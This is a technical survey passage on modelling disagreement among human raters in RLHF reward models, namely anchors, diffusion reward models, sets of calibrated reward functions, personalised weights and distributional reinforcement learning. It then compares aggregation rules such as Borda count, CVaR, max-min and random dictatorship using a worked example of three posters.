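Raters compare only outputs for the same prompt, so the scale of the reward can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. From comparisons alone, a developer can't tell whether a standard deviation of 2 for a concert poster means more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 for a safety notice. An unknown scale would be a minor problem if all prompts shared it, because their standard deviations could still be compared.

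Fang and colleagues solve this with anchors, which are coarse quality labels for single outputs. Each output gets two yes-or-no labels: whether its value reaches a lower threshold $\tau_1$, and whether it reaches a higher threshold $\tau_2$. Together they amount to "bad", "acceptable" or "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people who would say yes to each, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points where $\Phi$ equals those shares. Then

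$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 4 for acceptable and 7 for good. If 84% of people find a poster at least acceptable and 16% find it good, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so the standard deviation is 1.5 and the mean is 5.5. If the shares for a second poster are 63% and 37%, the mean is again 5.5, but the standard deviation is 4.5 because more people find it good and more find it less than acceptable.

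The training loss adds two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{votes}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{anchors}}$$

The first is the log score of the predicted vote shares, and the second is the log score of the three quality labels. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.1. Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimates of both mean and spread improve at a rate set by the size of the smaller dataset, so extra comparisons can't make up for too few labels. The thresholds should be far enough apart that the two labels give different information, but not so extreme that almost every output gets the same label.

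The proof assumes that everyone means the same thing by "good". If some people use the word more freely, their habit will appear in the model as a difference in taste. The proof also assumes a normal distribution. Two thresholds are not enough to show that one group likes a poster and another dislikes it, because a single broad curve fits the same two shares.

### What the anchors contain in practice

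In a simulation, Fang and colleagues drew each anchor label from the true distribution of values, as the theory requires. Their model recovered both the means and the spreads, and it still beat the model without anchors after they randomly changed 40% of the labels.

In the experiments on real text, however, the datasets had no suitable labels. To create them, the researchers had a single external model score each answer and split the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The external model was either Skywork, a strong reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models used as a judge. Each answer therefore has one label from one model, not a range of human opinions. If the trained model predicts a wide distribution, the reason may be that it can't predict the external model's label accurately. Some of the vote data was also artificial, because the "raters" in one of the four datasets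 were ten reward models. The researchers also discarded every pair with an evenly split vote, which removed the most divided cases.

The table shows results for the largest models, which started from Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on MultiPref votes. PPE Preference has about 16,000 pairs that people judged.

| | RewardBench accuracy | PPE Preference accuracy | PPE Preference Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
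| Bradley–Terry on vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| Mean and variance | 78.3% | 60.9% | 0.233 |
| With Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% | 0.228 |
| With DeepSeek Flash anchors | 83.1% | 61.0% | 0.230 |

The anchors helped a lot on RewardBench but very little in predicting human preferences. Some of the benefit probably comes from copying a better judge, since Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE Preference. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the model with DeepSeek Flash anchors outperformed DeepSeek Flash on both tests (81.7% and 57.6%). But none of the baselines had access to the quality labels. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels might have improved just as much, so the experiments don't show that a better estimate of the spread caused the improvement.

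HelpSteer2, another of the four datasets, has three to five human ratings for each answer, so the predicted spread could be tested directly. The paper instead reports accuracy and calibration for choices between answers. A developer who wants to use the method for posters could ask several people to rate each design as bad, acceptable or good, which would supply the labels that the proof assumes.

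### Generating ratings by diffusion

A normal distribution has only one peak, ten score levels are coarse, and estimated quantiles can cross. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing the distribution's shape in advance. Its model turns random noise into a plausible rating, much as a diffusion image generator turns noise into a picture.

A frozen language model first reads the prompt and the answer and summarises them as a list of numbers, $h$. During training, the method takes a real rating $r_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

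$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The step $t$ determines, through $\bar\alpha_t$, how much of the rating remains. A small network takes $r_t$, $t$ and $h$ as input and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the noise. To produce a rating, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. The predicted distribution is the histogram of 32 ratings produced this way.

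Suppose half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5. A network that predicted the rating directly would predict 3. The denoising network instead learns to move lightly noised ratings near 1 back to 1, because they almost certainly started there, and those near 5 back to 5. Each run from pure noise therefore ends near 1 or 5, and rarely at 3.

The main version trained on 569,000 answers with ratings for up to 19 attributes. A second version trained on 273,000 pairs with a known winner but no ratings, so Wang and colleagues assigned the two answers in each pair target scores one point apart, centred on zero, regardless of how much better the winner was. They also add a Bradley–Terry loss on the scores that the network recovers from the noise. An appendix shows that this loss is an upper bound on the loss for the whole distribution and that the two differ only when the scores vary, so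 minimising it favours less spread. The version trained on ratings is the better starting point for a developer who cares about disagreement.

On ordinary ranking tests, the main version averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores. ArmoRM averaged 62.3, one of Dorka's models 64.1, and a mean-and-variance model 66.1. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison, which had far more training data, averaged 76.9.

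### The comparison with repeated human ratings

Wang and colleagues then compared the predicted distributions with the separate ratings, from 0 to 4, that people gave the same answer in HelpSteer2. The simplest baseline always predicts the overall distribution of ratings, whatever the answer. Lower distances are better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, and the $L_1$ distance is twice the total variation.

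| | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness: same distribution for all | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness: diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness: same distribution for all | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer on all three measures. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of them, even though it uses no information about the answer being rated. The diffusion model did better on the measure that takes the order of the ratings into account, so it probably tended to predict ratings near the right level but not exactly on it.

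The distances look large partly because each answer had few raters. If opinion were divided 5–10–20–35–30 across the five levels and four people rated each answer, even a perfect model would have an average $L_1$ distance of 0.76. A more serious problem is that none of the baselines combines a separate average for each answer with a fixed amount of spread. An ordinary reward model with the same bell curve around every score would do this, and it might achieve much of the improvement in Wasserstein distance.

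Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model's output has several peaks when people disagree. They counted an output as having several peaks if its samples fell in separate regions of the scale. For helpfulness, the output had several peaks for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The results for correctness were nearly the same (37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%).

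Multiple peaks are therefore only loosely associated with disagreement. Human ratings of helpfulness differed by two or more points on 43% of answers. Given the rates above, this rises to about 53% among answers for which the model shows several peaks. Some of the apparent false alarms may be answers that people do disagree about, but on which the few raters happened to agree. Others may come from the sampling method, which amplifies the effect of the text on each sample by a factor of seven (a common technique in image generation). This can improve rankings, but the samples no longer follow the distribution that the network learned.

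### Disagreement between people and gaps in the model's knowledge

A wide distribution can mean that people disagree about an output (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the model has too little data to predict their opinions of it (epistemic uncertainty). Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method aims to capture only aleatoric uncertainty, so the distribution for a divisive output should stay wide even with unlimited data. Dorka has the same aim. But a model trained on limited data can't completely separate the two, because it must also assign some distribution to outputs unlike any in its training data.

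Wang and colleagues tested the diffusion model by having it choose the best of several answers, then setting aside the 30% of cases where its scores left the most doubt about the winner. On mathematics problems, this raised the share of correct choices from 50.8% to 57.0%. A solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong regardless of taste, so the spread in the scores must have reflected the model's difficulty in telling good solutions from bad. Such a spread is a useful warning that a choice may be wrong, but it shouldn't be read as a difference in taste. If the model can't follow the solutions, more ratings might not remove the spread, though a more capable model could.

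A developer can separate some of the uncertainty by training several models on different samples of the raters and outputs. If model $k$ predicts a mean of $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$, the total variance of the pooled predictions is

$$\text{average of } \sigma_k^2 \; + \; \text{variance of } \mu_k$$

Suppose five models all predict a mean rating of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for a poster. For another poster, each model predicts a standard deviation of only 0.5, but the means are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The total standard deviation is about 2 in both cases, but it comes from disagreement among people for the first poster and mostly from differences between the models for the second. Collecting more ratings would help with the second poster but would not reduce people's disagreement about the first. Comparing the models can miss errors that they all share, for instance because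 they started from the same language model, so a sample of outputs with many human ratings each remains the more reliable check.

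## Keeping several reward functions

A developer can keep several complete reward functions to avoid treating two posters' scores as independent. Each function scores every output and has a weight equal to the share of people it represents.

Two functions are enough for the three posters. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks them A-C-B, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them B-C-A. To predict a vote, the developer adds up the weights of the functions that give an output the higher score. This gives A 60% of the vote against either B or C, and C 60% against B, exactly as people voted. The two functions also show that the people who like A dislike B.

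### Matching every vote share

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn this idea into a training target. With $k$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1, the predicted vote share is

$$\hat p(a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(a) > r_j(b)]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if function $j$ scores $a$ above $b$, and 0 otherwise. A set of functions is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the predicted and true vote shares is at most $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Pairwise calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because the prediction has to be close on individual pairs. A constant forecast of 50% can satisfy ordinary calibration.

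The predicted votes depend only on the order of the scores within each function. The unknown scale that Fang and colleagues found in the mean-and-variance model therefore doesn't affect the predictions, but the scores are also not a reliable measure of how strongly people feel.

The method needs several raters per pair but no rater identifiers. Without identifiers, different sets of reward functions can produce the same votes. For example, a population of five equal groups that rank the posters A-C-B, A-B-C, C-A-B, B-A-C and C-B-A would give the same 60–40 result on every pair as the original population. But if people could choose among all three posters, 40% of this population would pick C, while nobody in the original population would. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any set of functions that matches the votes. They note that predicting choices among three or more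 outputs would require richer data, such as rankings. Knowing who cast each vote would also help, because everyone in the original population who picks A over B also picks A over C, while in the five-group population a third of those people pick C over A.

### How many functions are enough

The proof that a small set suffices starts by drawing $k$ people at random and giving each person's reward function an equal weight. The set then behaves like a panel of $k$ voters, so its expected squared error on a pair with vote share $p$ is

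$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

At least one possible panel must do as well as the average panel, so a set of 25 functions can reach an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, however large the population. 25 is the worst case, and the three posters need only two functions.

The proof doesn't show how to find the functions, because nobody can observe people's complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfect match is NP-hard even for a single prompt with exact vote shares, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in general unless P equals NP.

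A set of reward functions that matches the votes could still contain one that almost nobody would endorse. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme functions with a limited loss of accuracy, but the guarantee is weak when people often disagree. In the least divided of their four datasets, raters sided with the majority 84% of the time on average, so any single function must disagree with a random rater on at least 16% of pairs. If $\varepsilon$ starts at 0.01, any version of the guarantee strict enough to exclude a function in that dataset allows an error above 0.25. Always predicting 50% gives an error of at most 0.25, so a developer would have to inspect the functions directly.

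### Training the set one model at a time

The practical method trains a first reward model on the vote shares and then adds models that correct the remaining error. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B, and the first model scores A higher. On its own, that model predicts 100% for A, which is 40 percentage points too high. Training on this error pushes the second model to score B above A. The procedure then resets the weight given to each model, and weights of 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second would match the vote.

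The second model gets a similar push on other close pairs, even when different people are in the minority. A function in the set may therefore combine the views of several minorities instead of representing one coherent point of view.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. Three datasets had human raters, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used ten reward models instead. On new prompts, two to four functions already had a lower squared error than any single function could reach. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

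A single function used this way is a weak baseline, because it predicts 100% for one output in every pair. Its squared error on a 60–40 vote is at least 0.16, while a constant forecast of 50% has an error of 0.01. Over a whole dataset, the constant forecast has a lower error than the best possible single function whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. A harder test would compare against the vote shares predicted by one Bradley–Terry model, which can take any value between 0 and 100%.

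Having several functions does let a developer train a different system on each, which a single Bradley–Terry model does not. To see whether the systems would differ, the researchers had every function rank 100 answers to each of 50 new prompts, and the rankings differed clearly. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top answers were all neutral but varied in length and emphasis. For a question about the most difficult sport, however, the first and fifth functions ranked the same answer first.

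### Shared features with personal weights

If the data include rater identifiers, a developer can give each rater a reward function without training a separate model for every person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write person $h$'s reward for output $a$ as

$$r_h(a) = \sum_i w_{h,i}\, \phi_i(a)$$

Everyone shares the features $\phi_i$, but each person has their own weights $w_{h,i}$. For posters, one feature might measure ornament and another the warmth of the colours. Someone with weights of +2 and −1 would like ornate posters in cool colours. In practice the model learns the features from the votes, and the learned features may not have such clear meanings.

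Training fits the features and the raters' weights together. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, which is ordinary logistic regression and needs few comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues also analyse how well the training data represent the wider population. With $m$ raters who each judge $n$ pairs, the main term in their bound on the gap between the training loss and the population's loss is proportional to

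$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Collecting more votes per rater reduces only the $V_{\text{within}}$ part, so for a fixed number of votes the bound is lowest when every vote comes from a new rater. But a single vote gives little information about that rater's own weights, so learning personal reward functions still requires several votes from each person.

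The main experiment used simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. A model that fitted personal weights to features learned without rater identifiers did no better than one that ignored rater identity. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, though both date from 2024 and newer models may do better.

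This test favours the method because the simulated raters judge in the way the method is built to model, by adding up fixed features. In a more realistic test, existing reward models stood in for the users, and the method matched or beat the simpler models in most cases. The researchers had first removed every example on which two or fewer of these stand-ins disagreed with the majority. On another test, the method scored 61.6%, about the same as the 61.5% for variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a hidden description of each user from their votes.

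### Correcting for how people use a scale

Some differences between raters come from how they use the numbers. One person may give a decent answer 60 out of 100 where another gives it 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a straight line for each rater $j$:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

Here $r$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, $\beta_j$ is the rater's baseline, and $\alpha_j$ is how far their ratings move when the score changes. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average. The person's own estimate gets the weight

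$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Suppose $\tau^2$ is 100 and someone's baseline appears to be 20 points above average. If $V_j$ is 300, the method raises their predicted ratings by only 5 points. If many ratings have reduced $V_j$ to 25, it raises them by 16.

The method needs numerical ratings and persistent rater identifiers, but no retraining of the reward model. For 1,394 people in PRISM, it reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale (8.6%). Adjusting only each person's baseline reduced the error by 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from learning that some people give higher ratings in general. The correction made predictions worse at around three ratings per person and started to help at about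 five. It made predictions worse for 28% of people. Demographic data could not replace the individual ratings, because only gender, of six characteristics, was detectably related to the baseline, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

The correction can't improve predictions of which of two posters someone will choose, because it is a rising straight line, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. In PRISM, accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without it. It is more useful before averaging ratings or fitting a distribution to them, when differences in how people use the scale could look like differences in taste. But it can't distinguish someone who rates generously from someone who enjoys the outputs more. It can also increase error. In a related test that grouped HelpSteer2 coherence ratings by prompt, the error fell by 42% with one underlying language model but rose by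 171% with another.

### A jury of reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses personal reward functions to choose a system's answer by vote. A language model writes several candidate answers, a "jury" of reward functions fitted to different people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As in Barreto and colleagues' model, the functions share features and differ in their weights. When a society's values change, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people and fits only their weights.

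Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with invented weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. With 20 comparisons per person, the fitted functions ranked 86–91% of answer pairs the same way as the true ones. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the most frequent winner was the same under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff voting chose the 16th-century juries' favourite, while Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts wins in pairwise contests, chose the 20th-century juries' favourite.

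A jury makes the voting rule an explicit choice that people can examine and dispute. It doesn't account for how strongly jurors feel, because each juror contributes only a ranking. For the three posters, A wins under all four rules, even though it has the lowest average utility.

Freedman also proposes dropping jurors after a fixed number of periods, $\omega$. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per period, outdated views add at most $(\omega - 1)\delta/2$ to the distance between the jury and the current population. A shorter term reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors. The bound holds only if the original features can still describe people's values. Refitting the weights will not account for a new concern that none of the features captures. The experiment could not test for this failure because the simulated people of every century judged by the same six known features.

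### Where personalisation fails

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting individual preferences for text. Two of their three datasets used simulated users, and the third used the five people who compared Reddit summaries. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between methods reached 36%. A separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method also learned from other users' votes and improved on that baseline by up to 6%. On the Reddit summaries, where people mostly agreed, personalisation helped little. The possible benefit is limited by how well a pooled model already does and by how consistently each person chooses.

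Looking up a user's three most relevant past choices and adding them to a language model's prompt did little better than guessing, perhaps because the model was small. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on a pooled model. A method trained to learn from a few examples did much better. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, it approached the accuracy of an individual model trained on all of that user's data.

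Average accuracy can hide how well a method works for particular users. An individual reward model captured the preferences of the simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority, but the method with the best average accuracy captured them only partly. Sharing data between users helps when they are similar, but it can shift the predictions for an unusual user towards everyone else's preferences.

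Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that had already learned to judge both, then trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% after training on the two simulated datasets, but stayed about the same after training on the Reddit data. Personal taste may not be the whole cause, because further training on any narrow dataset can erode what a model learned before. Barreto and colleagues note that their design could include features for agreed standards such as safety, with the same weight for everyone.

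*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,830 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair met a particular user's stated needs, and the other was written to ignore them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a highest accuracy of 75.9% in any subject area. Personalised methods, including VPL, scored between 49% and 68%. But the data contained only one question per user, so the researchers needed to adapt methods designed to learn from several questions per user.

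The main test withheld the user's profile, so the 75.9% also doesn't measure how well the model used information about the person. The model may have succeeded partly by choosing answers that were better in general, since human checkers rated the matching answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6. Ma and colleagues report that adding the raw profile made ordinary reward models less accurate.

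When each person supplies few votes, a few shared reward functions can work better than one for everyone or one per person. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, alternate between assigning each user to the reward function that best fits their labels and refitting each function mainly on its assigned users. They simulated 30 users who each labelled 50 or 100 clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. Systems trained on three or five functions satisfied users better than systems trained on pooled or individual data, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The simulated users were scripted with three preferences each, so modelling people's tastes in text or design might require more functions.

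### One person or a whole population

If 51% of people prefer poster A to poster B, a system that always shows A satisfies 51% of them. Showing A at random 51% of the time and B the rest satisfies slightly fewer, about 50%. Barreto and colleagues use this example to argue that the system should find out who the user is before choosing. If it could predict each person's taste perfectly, everyone would get the poster they prefer.

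Personal predictions are imperfect, and their value depends on how divided people are. A personal model that is right 70% of the time does much better than showing everyone the majority's favourite when people split 51–49, but worse when they split 80–20. A developer should therefore compare personal predictions with the vote share, and use both where possible.

Group membership can help when there are too few votes to model each person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, learn from one comparison per user and vary the output according to each user's groups, which may overlap. They tested this on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have given 1.08 times the average utility that the group received. The figure was 1.28 for a method that served everyone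 the same mixture. If group membership is unrelated to taste, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of a system that treats everyone alike.

Predicting an individual's preferences is the right aim when the output is for one person, the system is allowed to use that person's past choices, and their taste is stable enough to learn. One example is a slide template for a user's own presentations. A poster in a railway station has to serve everyone who passes it, so the developer needs to know how opinion is divided. They also need to know this when the user is unknown, or when a client wants a few alternatives that appeal to different people.

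Good predictions about individuals can still misrepresent the population if the developer counts only each person's most likely choice. Suppose each person would choose poster A 60% of the time. The best single guess for every person is A, so counting those guesses would predict a unanimous vote. Averaging the individual probabilities gives the correct 60%. A model can also predict that 60% exactly without being able to predict which poster any particular person would choose.

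## Training a system on a spread of rewards

A developer who can predict how opinion is spread must still decide what the system should produce. If 60% of people value a poster at 6 and the other 40% value it at 0, the developer has to judge whether it is better or worse than a poster that everybody values at 5. Distributional reinforcement learning learns whole distributions of reward, but its best-known algorithms still choose the action with the highest average reward.

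### The return as a random variable

An agent playing a game earns rewards over many moves. Its return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Z = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The return is random because the game contains chance events and because the agent may vary its moves. Standard algorithms learn only the average return $Q(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $x$. They rely on Bellman's equation, which splits that average into the next reward and everything after it:

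$$Q(x,a) = E[R(x,a)] + \gamma\, E[Q(X',A')]$$

Here $X'$ and $A'$ are the next situation and the next action. Bellemare and colleagues take the averages out:

$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma\, Z(X',A')$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose a move earns 1 point, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next position is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The move's return is then equally likely to be 10 or 1. A standard algorithm would store the average, 5.5, which never occurs. DeepMind (2017), explaining the work to general readers, called such a figure an "unrealisable average".

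To learn the distributions, an agent can start from inaccurate guesses and repeatedly replace each with the right-hand side of the equation. If its way of playing stays fixed, each round reduces the largest error, measured in Wasserstein distance, to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. If the agent improves its play as it learns, the averages still converge, but the distributions may not. For example, if one action always gives 0 points and another wins or loses 1 point with equal chance, their averages tie, and an agent that breaks ties inconsistently can switch between the two distributions forever.

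### Two ways to store a distribution

C51, the categorical algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, uses a neural network to assign a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. An update multiplies every stored return by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. The result usually falls between two of the allowed values, so the algorithm divides its probability between them. If the allowed values were whole numbers and $\gamma$ were 0.9, a reward of 1 and a stored return of 2 would give $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, and 80% of the probability would go to 3 and 20% to 2. The network then trains on the result as it would on an ordinary classification target. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) later proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of learning from samples converges.

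Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead fix the probabilities and adjust the returns during training. With four returns, for instance, each represents a quarter of the outcomes. The developer no longer has to guess the range of possible returns in advance. The training loss is the lopsided penalty that Dorka later used for reward models. It is used in place of minimising the Wasserstein distance directly, which generally leads to the wrong distribution when done on random samples.

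Across 57 Atari games, C51's median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DQN, the algorithm it was built on, which learns only average returns. Dabney and colleagues report a further 33% gain in the median. Apart from occasional random moves, C51 always took the action with the highest average return, so its gain over DQN came from learning better, not from treating risk differently. Bellemare and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gain. In *Space Invaders*, for example, the network kept the chance of losing the game separate from the chance of surviving, whereas DQN would have averaged the two outcomes. They left using the full distribution to choose actions to future work.

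### When the randomness is the judge

RLHF usually gives one reward per output and nothing after it, so the equation shrinks to

$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the output and $R$ is the score from a randomly chosen person. A distributional reward model already predicts this distribution, so Bellman's equation has no work to do, and a developer who trains a system to make single posters gains nothing from C51.

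The equation matters again if the task has several steps, such as a design that goes through rounds of revision. But it assumes that each reward is independent of the return that follows, and the same person usually judges every round. Suppose there are two rounds, each worth 10 to the same half of the population and 0 to the rest. With no discounting, the total is 20 for that half and 0 for the rest. The equation would predict 20 for a quarter of people, 10 for half and 0 for a quarter. The average is right, but the predicted disagreement is much milder than the real one. Including the judge's identity or taste in the description of the situation during training would fix this.

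The average also means something different when the randomness comes from people. A player who takes the same gamble a thousand times gets close to the average return per game, but the forty people who value poster A at 0 get nothing from it, even though the other sixty value it at 6.

Standard training discards the spread of rewards, so the spread affects the system only if the developer chooses a rule that uses it. The basic update makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward, averaged over many answers. The expected update is the same whether the reward is one random person's score or the mean score of the whole population, and the random score only adds noise. A developer who fits a distribution and then trains on its mean can therefore get the same result as with an accurate single-score model. Li and colleagues trained their chatbot on the mean in this way.

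### What different rules do with three posters

Sixty people value A at 6, B at 1 and C at 5, and forty value A at 0, B at 9 and C at 5.

| Rule | A | B | C | What the system produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | A |
| Average value | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | C |
| Lowest decile | 0 | 1 | 5 | C |
| Value to the worst-off group | 0 | 1 | 5 | C |
| Share of first choices | 60% | 40% | 0% | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

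Developers get Borda count by default, from ordinary training without a penalty. It caps each person's influence but ignores how much people care, so A wins despite having the lowest average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that under Borda count, when two outputs are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the vote moves one of them from never appearing to always appearing. Nash learning, a training method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in a majority vote, has the same weakness. It would also pick A, which beats both other posters.

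The average reward reflects how much people care, but it requires scores that are comparable between people and lets a large gain for some offset a loss to others.

### Guarding against bad outcomes

A developer who worries about outputs that some people detest can rank outputs by a low quantile, such as the lowest decile, which is the score that 10% of people fall at or below. This protects a sizeable minority but not a small one. If 8 people in 100 value a poster at 0 and the rest value it at 6, its lowest decile is 6, and it ranks above C. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging over the whole tail. The ten least satisfied people give the same poster an average of 1.2, so it ranks below C.

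The objection to both rules is that they disregard everyone outside the tail. If 85 people value a poster at 10 and 15 value it at 4, its average is 9.1 but its lowest decile is 4, so the rule still prefers C, which everyone values at 5. A design studio that followed either rule would rarely produce anything that people love.

Dorka uses a smoother rule, which ranks outputs by

$$E\left[-e^{-\lambda r}\right]$$

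A low score $r$ lowers the overall value much more than a high one raises it, and $\lambda$ sets how much more. Poster A is as good as one that everybody values at 3.2 when $\lambda = 0.1$, but only as good as one that everybody values at 0.9 when $\lambda = 1$. The rule takes every rater into account, but it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten. Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons leave a separate unknown scale for each prompt, so a reward model trained only on comparisons could make the system strongly avoid risk on one prompt and almost ignore it on the next.

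Every rule of this kind also penalises outputs whose predicted spread is wide only because the model was trained on few ratings of similar outputs. That may be sensible for safety, but in design it would push the system away from anything unusual, whether people disliked it or had never rated anything like it.

Max-min rules use groups of people instead of a tail, and choose whatever is best for the worst-off group. The case for them is that no group can be sacrificed to please a larger one. But someone has to define the groups, and Kim and colleagues note that these methods generally need to know which group each rater belongs to. If every person counts as a group, one person can decide the outcome. Suppose just one of the hundred people valued A and B at 1 and C at 0. The rule would switch from C to B, and the average value would fall from about 5 to about 4.

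The result also depends on whether a developer applies the rule to each output or to the system's behaviour over time. Suppose half the population values one poster at 10 and another at 0, the other half feels the reverse, and everyone values a third poster at 3. A developer who applies the rule to each poster would choose the third, because each of the first two leaves half the people with 0. But a system that alternates between the first two gives everybody an average of 5. Someone who sees many posters may well prefer that, but someone who sees only one could be left with 0.

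### Producing outputs in proportion to opinion

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a system distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as the population it represents. For the posters, this means choosing A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never, if each person would name only their favourite. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship because it amounts to picking a person at random and doing what that person wants.

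The clearest use is simulating survey respondents, where a system should give each answer as often as real people do. Sorensen and colleagues argue more broadly that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values. Under the usual training, the forty people who like B would never see it, whereas under this method they see it 40% of the time. The rule is also hard to manipulate. The forty cannot raise B's share above 40% however they vote, and naming C as their favourite instead would get them a poster they value less. Kim and colleagues compare rules on four formal properties, including proportionality and a limit on what a group can gain by manipulation. Random dictatorship has all four, while Borda count lacks both proportionality and that limit.

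The rule's main weakness is that it ignores second choices. If the system produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, the sixty people who prefer A get an average value of 4.0 and the forty who prefer B get 3.6. Both groups would do better if the system always produced C. The rule also gives people their favourite only 52% of the time, compared with 60% if the system always produced A.

Sorensen and colleagues list further limits. The system would voice harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first rules some responses out. Many open-ended requests have no record of how often people would give each response. A general-purpose chatbot also has no obvious target population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends that developers state whose judgements define success, whether everyone's, one country's or one subgroup's.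 A system that accurately represents one of these groups can misrepresent another.

Comparisons also do not determine first choices, since the same 60–40 votes fit a population in which 40% of people put C first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations are consistent with the votes and train towards a compromise that gives every group at least some fraction of its proportional share. A poster's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest vote share, because everyone who likes it best votes for it in every pair. At most 60% of people can therefore put A first, and at most 40% each can put B or C first.

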